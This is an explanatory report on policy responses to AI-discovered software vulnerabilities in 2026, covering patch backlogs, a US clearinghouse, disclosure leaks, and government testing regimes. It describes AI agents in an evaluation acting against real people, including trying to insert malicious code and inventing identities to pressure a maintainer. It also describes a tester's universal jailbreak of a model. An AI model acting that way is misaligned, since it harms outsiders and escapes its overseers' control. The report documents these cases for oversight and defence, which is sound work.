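Open-source projects are further behind on fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches at the start of November. Maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, depending on which count is right.

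Another backlog builds up before the reports go out. Outside firms had not yet checked about 31,600 of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source code. If most of these are real, as most of the checked ones were, checking them faster would mostly move the backlog to maintainers who already have too much to do.

Luta Security, a firm that advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports, says, "Bug identification was never the bottleneck. Process is." Suppose a project receives reports of 50 confirmed flaws a month and its volunteers can fix 20. The backlog grows by 30 a month, and a better search tool would make it grow faster. Merging duplicate reports would slow the growth, and ranking the reports would direct the 20 repairs to the worst flaws, but the backlog shrinks only when the project can fix more flaws each month than are reported.

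Even a finished patch can fail to reach the people who need it. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found one reason: when a flaw gets its number in the CVE catalogue late or not at all, projects that depend on the faulty code may not hear that they need an update. Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

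### What section 2 of the order requires

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 deals with defence, while section 3 deals with the review of new models. Section 2 gave most agencies 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to act. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritise protecting their own networks. The White House budget office had to look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. Another agency had 60 days to widen the government's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists.

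CISA had to issue binding directives to other civilian agencies. It issued the main one on 10 June. CISA (2026) described the directive as a way to fix high-risk flaws rapidly while putting off work on lower-risk ones. According to CyberScoop, agencies should give priority to a flaw when:

- it affects a system exposed to the public internet;
- an attacker can fully automate the attack;
- the attack gives control of the system;
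- there is evidence that attackers are already using it.

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, which puts the start date at about 7 December.

The low rate of exploitation supports this approach. If attackers use only about one recorded flaw in 70, an agency that treats every flaw as urgent spends most of its effort on flaws that nobody will attack. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and models that write exploits cheaply could make more flaws worth attacking, which would require changing the four criteria.

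CISA has applied the same thinking to its public advice. In September it stopped publishing weekly lists of new vulnerabilities, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*.

The order also directs CISA to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools may include covered frontier models. A small utility could then get access to a restricted model without having to meet a developer's criteria for importance.

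Little is publicly known about how that would work. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for wider access to tools. A model would also solve only part of a small operator's problem. A rural hospital usually can't rewrite the software in its scanners, so it has to wait for the manufacturer's patch, find a time when it can switch the machines off, and have somebody available to install the patch. If a machine can't be patched, the hospital needs advice on other ways to reduce the risk, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

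Some states have started their own programmes. In August, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a California programme that covers state systems and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said it was already working. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Pentagon. White House (2026) credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with helping build it, but did not name them. Anthropic had promised on 30 June to join. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* quoted an official saying Mythos would be among the models used to search for flaws.

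The order gives the clearinghouse four main tasks.

| Task | How officials mean to do it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid duplicate scans | Coordinate who searches which software | Researchers outside the scheme will search whatever they like |
| Validate flaws | Use AI to check reports and merge duplicates | The organisations that find flaws now do much of this themselves |
| Rank repairs | Have government and industry engineers decide what is most urgent | Nobody has to follow the ranking |
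| Distribute patches | Send fixes and advice to software makers and operators | Operators still have to install them |

*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes how a flaw report moves through the system. Gold Eagle's platform collects AI-generated reports, sorts them and passes selected ones to VINCE, an older system for coordinated disclosure. VINCE lets the finder, the software's maker and a coordinator work on a case together. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built VINCE and has run it since 2020. Ordinary reports still go straight to VINCE, and some finders can stay anonymous.

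In September CISA moved its own cases to a successor, VINCE-NT, which it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists better sorting of urgent reports and more automated publication of advisories among the improvements. It is unclear how Gold Eagle connects to the new system.

Officials have said even less about results. At the launch they said Gold Eagle was receiving and ranking flaws, but there seems to be no public count of the flaws it has validated or the patches it has helped deliver. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should set a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". That advice still seems right, because without a baseline, a rise in the number of patches could reflect a rise in the number of flaws.

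### Whether the government should run it

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse because "the private sector is doing a great job here". Several industry projects overlap with it, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Stamos would instead rebuild CISA, noting that Congress had already given it the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities before the Trump administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships.

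The government can contribute intelligence about which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which volunteer maintainers have no way to get themselves. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was "a really important role for the government". He was less impressed by the plan to validate reports, because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris thought coordinating scans would more realistically help by stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's work.

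Critics also object to the Treasury's leading role, which may be explained by large banks being among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon that handles cases in VINCE, for decades and already work with CISA, but have no such ties to the Treasury. She also warned that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. This delay would add to the time reports already wait for maintainers to deal with them. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

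According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, CISA replied that the clearinghouse supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting flaws to a program's maintainers and to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needed national coordination. That would be a smaller job than the White House advertised, but Gold Eagle might have the capacity to do it.

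### Why companies hesitate to report

A company that reports an unfixed flaw in its own systems gives the government evidence that those systems are insecure. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending flaws to Gold Eagle, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026).

The main legal protection for companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company meets the act's conditions, the act limits its liability for sharing that information with the government and exempts the information from public-records requests. The act also protects competitors that share information from antitrust claims. K&L Gates cautions that these protections are not automatic. A report that goes through a university's platform might not legally count as sharing with the federal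 government.

The act also keeps expiring. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, the latest of which runs until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended to 2035. At the launch, a senior official told reporters that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

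Independent researchers depend on a weaker protection, a 2022 policy in which the Justice Department directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and a later administration can withdraw it.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

Anyone who broke into a database of unpatched flaws would get a list of ways into many other systems. Luta Security suggested that attackers would have little reason to hack a thousand organizations if they could breach one such database instead. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems.

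The longer flaws stay unfixed, the more an attacker could steal from a clearinghouse that stores reports of them. If flaws arrive and are fixed at the same steady rate, the average number waiting equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each takes to fix. For example, a hypothetical clearinghouse that receives 100 flaws a day holds 9,000 unfixed flaws if patches take 90 days on average, and 3,000 if they take 30. Faster patching therefore limits what a breach of the clearinghouse would expose, as well as protecting the software itself. If reports arrive faster than flaws can be fixed, the backlog keeps growing and the clearinghouse becomes a more valuable target.

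When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Officials said they were still building a way to share details of flaws with the people who need them without leaks. The choice of Carnegie Mellon offers some reassurance, because a federally funded research centre has to avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. Software makers therefore have less reason to fear that it will exploit what it learns, but those rules do little to protect the data from outside hackers.

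Luta Security advises checking every user and device each time, restricting access strictly and planning for a break-in. The operators could also store less information. A coordinator may need to know that a flaw exists, how serious it is and who can fix it, while the working exploit stays with the finder.

Government networks are also vulnerable. In November 2026, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack and did not disclose what the attackers might have accessed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The hack is awkward for the Treasury because it leads the clearinghouse, though no known evidence connects the hack to Gold Eagle.

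### The PHP leak

The PHP2Shell flaws leaked in October 2026, partly through Calif's accidental video and Chainguard's early release. The leak did not require anyone to break into a database, and neither company seems to have meant any harm.

A simple model shows why long embargo lists are fragile. If each of *n* organisations has an independent chance *q* of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is

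1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With an illustrative *q* of 1%, the chance is about 10% for 10 organisations and 39% for 50. In practice *q* also rises with time, and the PHP flaw had to stay secret for ten weeks. But a shorter list also has a drawback, because distributors left off it start preparing their updates only when the public and the attackers learn of the flaw. Gold Eagle faces the same choice each time it shares an unpatched flaw with operators.

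Shortening the embargo is another option. The GNOME project, which makes a desktop for Linux computers, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August, according to a mailing-list message that Openwall (2026) published. Most GNOME maintainers who fix a flaw during the embargo do so in the first 30 days, so the longer deadline mainly prolonged the secrecy. The same rule would have been dangerous for PHP because it would have made the flaws public around 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch.

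The leak caused disruption before anyone knew how much damage attackers could do. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's postmortem. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The maintainers had a patch almost ready when the leak happened, which probably helped a great deal, because a leak in August would have left administrators with nothing to install.

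### Outages and hurried patching

Patches sometimes break working software, so administrators usually test a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere. A three-day deadline leaves less time for that testing.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), described a possible indirect link to AI through organisations' rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

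There is little evidence for that link. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, but nobody has publicly attributed the other four to it, and Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Large networks also fail for ordinary reasons, so five failures in a week could be a coincidence. To show that patching is causing more outages, researchers would need to know how many each organisation normally has and how many began soon after an update.

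But one confirmed case shows that the risk is real. It also gives CISA's directive a second justification, because an agency that can put off low-risk patches has more time to test them and can rush only the patches for the few flaws that require it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained the warning in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure.

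The problem lies in the mathematics, so no maintainer can fix it by patching one program. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, and two computers can switch only when both support the new method. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish moving their critical systems sooner.

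OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptography flaws first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. They had been more open about earlier, less dangerous findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, explained attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use.

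Secrecy makes more sense here than it did for PHP, because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years and a published method could be useful to attackers throughout. Withholding the algorithms' names also harms defenders less than it might seem to, since the advice to adopt the post-quantum standards is the same whichever ones are affected. But an organisation that cannot replace everything at once doesn't know which algorithms to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

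Outsiders had to rely on partial confirmation. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Johnson (2026) similarly read the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not break a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price had nevertheless fallen sharply.

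Another drawback of telling one government first is that the NSA could use a weakness in widely used encryption for its own spying. Its public call for a faster switch is some evidence that it did not want to keep the weaknesses for itself, but the companies have not said how long it knew about them before that call. Most foreign governments and companies had no part in deciding what to reveal.

Secrecy also depends on who can use the models. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies were restricting access to the research, but a user with a similar model could ask it to look for the same weaknesses. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, and they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

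## How other governments are building access, testing and defence

Britain could confirm December's cryptographic weaknesses because the US government had briefed it. Many governments have no such arrangement, although their hospitals, banks and power companies run much the same software as American ones and attackers can reach them just as easily. The companies with the strongest models are American, so a country without a leading developer depends on one of them to offer it a model and on the US government to allow it. Governments in this position have bargained for access, set up institutes to test models, and passed laws on what they can control directly, such as the products sold in their markets.

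### The EU's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access to a Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced the first one. In May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament warned the European Commission that EU rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers over AI began in August.

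Anthropic then offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Some early reports said the agency already had the model, but an ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still agreeing the conditions. One of these was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A government that runs a foreign company's model on its own systems may reveal weaknesses in those systems to the company. Agence Europe quoted a source who said the EU also needed a framework to guarantee secure access.

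The US export-control order of 12 June interrupted the process. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5. According to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, the agency also had GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

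The order was in force for 18 of the 156 days between Anthropic's April announcement and the Commission's confirmation, so it explains only part of the delay. The US government may have influenced the rest, because Anthropic continued to coordinate foreign access with US officials after the order ended. ENISA got OpenAI's Astra within about a week of its release, though the comparison slightly favours OpenAI because Astra was heading for general sale, while Anthropic has never sold Mythos 5 to the public.

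The Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. Neither side has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's copy, and a test with the filters on could miss much of what the model can do. Access for testing can tell officials how dangerous a model is, but it does little directly for organisations such as hospitals, which still need someone to find and fix flaws in their software.

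### What other allies can count on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Mythos while ENISA was still negotiating. Germany had no access at first, although its cybersecurity agency was in contact with Anthropic, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. OpenAI has briefed members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on its cyber model. A briefing helps officials prepare, but it doesn't let them use the model to search their own networks for flaws.

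The June order covered every foreign person, including those from close US allies. In *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, Rieger (2026) described shockwaves through Canada's technology industry. Glasswing membership did not guarantee companies such as BT and Hitachi access to the newest models.

It is still unclear whether the unpublished US framework limits what developers may share with allies, as Conner noted in October. This matters most to governments that want to test a model before release. If the framework restricts sharing during the US review, an allied institute might get the model only days before the public does, too late to warn the organisations it advises.

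A government can reduce this dependence by using models that nobody can withdraw. The Next Web reported that the French bank BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral began work on a European alternative to Mythos during the dispute. Open-weight models are available sooner. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best one AISI had tested, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A defender could run GLM-5.2 without permission from Anthropic or the US government. But the models it matched came out before Mythos Preview, which brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

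### How the UK tests models

AISI, a research organisation within the UK's science ministry, has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. Developers treat it as a trusted testing partner and let it switch off their safety classifiers.

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

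A real attack involves many such steps across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

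AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, a nearly threefold increase per year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, a roughly sixfold increase per year.

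AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten even the faster trend. The exact numbers for these models mean little, though, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also capped how much text a model could read and write on each task, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

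AISI also tests safeguards. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Findings like these rarely appear in public launch announcements, and they are a good argument for having a tester outside the company.

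### The Zero Energy test

AISI's earlier test ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because their builders had planted flaws that led to the goal. For its next range, Zero Energy, AISI designed a company network with likely attacks in mind and had the design reviewed for security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) says that the network had no planted way in.

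GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 test runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

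If the 12 runs were independent and the model's true success rate were *s*, the chance of it succeeding in all 12 would be *s*¹². That chance is below 5% when *s* is less than about 78%, so the true rate is probably higher than that. This calculation covers only this network.

The test also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the error alone was not enough to get in. The gap between Sol and the two Astra models supports OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical. It is stronger evidence than the company's own tests on two hardened targets, because the model had to find a route through a whole network. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response, which would show more about how models perform against well-defended companies.

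The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, responded to AISI's results the same day. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the NCSC also told organisations to reassess their resilience now. British companies thus get advice based on AISI's results within hours, even if they cannot use the model themselves.

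AISI has also tried using frontier models for defence. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers used them to look for wrongly configured settings in the institute's own research systems.

### When the tester becomes a source of risk

Testing a model with its filters off can endanger outsiders, as AISI found in July 2026. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and gave them internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

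The behaviour began on 25 July, and no system was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

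The incident gives developers a reason to ask about security before they give a foreign agency a model. It also makes testing more expensive for new institutes, which need secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute modelled on the British one. The institute will mainly assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, and will also work with similar bodies abroad on shared standards, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. It began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

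Germany's institute is so far mostly a joint project of two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) handles other safety questions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in a report that both agencies are also regulators. BNetzA is Germany's central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act. If a developer voluntarily gave the German institute an unreleased model, BNetzA could in theory use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against that developer.

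LawAI therefore suggests that the institute pass only general findings to the two agencies and keep information about individual developers confidential. This would probably make companies more willing to cooperate. Britain's institute, AISI, has had excellent access without any enforcement powers, but it also started earlier and has more money, so its independence may not be the main reason. Under strict separation, a regulator also might not hear about a serious flaw in a model already on sale.

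Germany will also have to compete for staff. AISI has £66 million a year and pays more than the rest of the British civil service, while German public-sector salaries are far below what AI companies offer. Proposed budgets for the German institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. LawAI recommends setting it up as a federally owned company, which could pay above the normal pay scale if parliament passed a law allowing it. When the report appeared, the government had not decided on the institute's legal form or permanent location.

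### How the EU's AI Act treats hacking ability

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any Europe-wide risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

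The Act itself sets no limit on hacking ability. The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, including offensive hacking, which covers both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Each developer still defines the level of risk it will accept. OpenAI can therefore use its High and Critical levels as part of its compliance in Europe, but it must apply them consistently and explain its decisions to the Commission's AI Office.

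The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. This part of the Act started on schedule, although the Commission has agreed to cut back other parts to help European companies compete. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, a small team for supervising companies that release new frontier models every few months.

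These powers suit a regulator worried about a dangerous product but are much less useful to a government that wants the product for defence. The Commission can require access to test a model on the European market, but the Act gives it no power to make Anthropic supply Mythos to a Portuguese water company. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe altogether, which would leave the Commission with little power over it.

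### European rules on reporting and repairing flaws

The EU has more control over software makers and infrastructure operators. The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell digital products in the EU, and the NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and transport.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | A flaw that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | An incident that seriously disrupts the organisation's services or harms others |
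| First warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw; about a month for an incident | About a month |
| Deadline for patching | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days |
| Start date | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | National laws due by 17 October 2024, which many countries missed |

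The European laws set strict deadlines for telling the authorities about a problem but not for fixing it. CISA's directive in the US instead sets a three-day deadline for fixing the most urgent flaws. The European approach is more realistic for a maker whose patch needs months of work, as PHP's did. But it gives less protection against a maker that is simply slow, at least until December 2027, when manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay".

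Most flaws found by AI will not trigger a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody is known to be exploiting them. A flaw like PHP2Shell in a commercial product could have gone unreported throughout the ten weeks of secrecy if no attacker had found it. Excluding such flaws keeps the number of reports manageable and limits how many secret flaws collect on the central reporting platform, which ENISA runs.

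Another duty, due to take effect in December 2027, could help with the backlog in open-source software. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component will have to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has already written. Many companies build products on open-source code that volunteers maintain, so the rule would move some of the repair work to organisations with paid engineers.

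### Faster attacks and older laws in the UK and Japan

The UK and Japan wrote their main new cybersecurity laws before models could break into a hardened test network in an afternoon. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extends existing rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It also uses the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines. An attack that takes about five hours, as AISI's fastest run did, may succeed long before the first report arrives. The report can still help other targets, especially if the same AI-driven campaign is hitting many organisations at once.

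Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, allows the government to analyse certain communications data for signs of attacks. It also allows the police or, in grave cases, the armed forces to respond to an attack by breaking into the attacker's server and disabling it. An independent commission must approve these operations in advance, except in emergencies. Attacks by AI agents could make that exception routine, because officials would have only hours to decide. Disabling one server may also achieve less against agents that can quickly set up another. Japan plans to have the whole system working in 2027.

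### China's domestic rules

China has leading developers of its own, so its government depends less on American companies. Under its main safety checks on AI, developers of many public chatbots must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. These checks were designed mostly to catch political and other banned content, not to address hacking. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks.

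China may adopt more detailed rules, since a wider AI law has been on its legislative agenda for some years. Such a law could require developers to test models for hacking ability before release. That would matter well beyond China, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The proposed export controls would do little to stop those releases.

Since 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. They must report even flaws that nobody has exploited, usually before a patch exists. As AI finds more flaws, the Chinese state will learn of more zero-days, which it could use for defence or for spying. The rules also forbid people in China to give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in China may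 therefore tell PHP's maintainers about a flaw in PHP, but not a foreign clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle.

### Who tests, who chooses and what is binding

| | Who tests hacking ability | Who chooses the users of a restricted model | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Developers, and the NSA and other agencies through a voluntary review | The developer, with the government involved for the strongest models | Export controls; patching deadlines for federal agencies |
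| UK | AISI, by agreement with developers | The developer | Security and incident-reporting rules for essential services |
| EU | Developers, by law; the Commission can also test, and ENISA has begun to | The developer | The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 |
| Germany | The new institute, still being built up | The developer | EU law, and Germany's own law to carry out NIS2 |
| China | Developers, with security assessments for many public services | The developer, subject to export rules | Registration of public AI services; reporting of vulnerabilities within 48 hours |

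The EU has the most binding rules for models, and the UK has published some of the most informative tests, but neither decides who may use an American model. Foreign organisations can now apply for Mythos themselves, but US officials help review applications for the highest tier. A German grid operator that wants to use Mythos for a test attack on its own control systems may therefore need a favourable review from US officials as well as Anthropic's approval.

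## How companies are revising their own security rules

Most organisations will never apply for Mythos or have a say in who gets it, but they still have to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Many also now let capable agents work inside their own networks. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, advises British organisations on "agentic offensive frameworks". Attackers now use these tools, which were built for authorised break-in tests, to run AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Companies are therefore mostly tightening the rules they already had and adding new ones for agents.

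### NIST's framework and its draft profile for AI

Many companies organise their security around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary and now in version 2.0. It lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each organisation chooses how to achieve them.

NIST is writing a supplement on AI to its Cybersecurity Framework. The latest published version is the preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Public comment closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing the comments in mid-November. Its project page now calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile*, because US agencies have begun replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

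The draft covers three concerns and gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each of them.

| Concern | What it covers | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, with their data and suppliers | List the services that depend on AI and tell the teams that run them |
| Defend | Using AI to find and stop attacks | Set a confidence level below which a person must check the AI's finding before anyone acts on it |
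| Thwart | Resisting attacks that use AI | Train staff to expect convincing fake voices and videos, and add automatic protection to email and logins |

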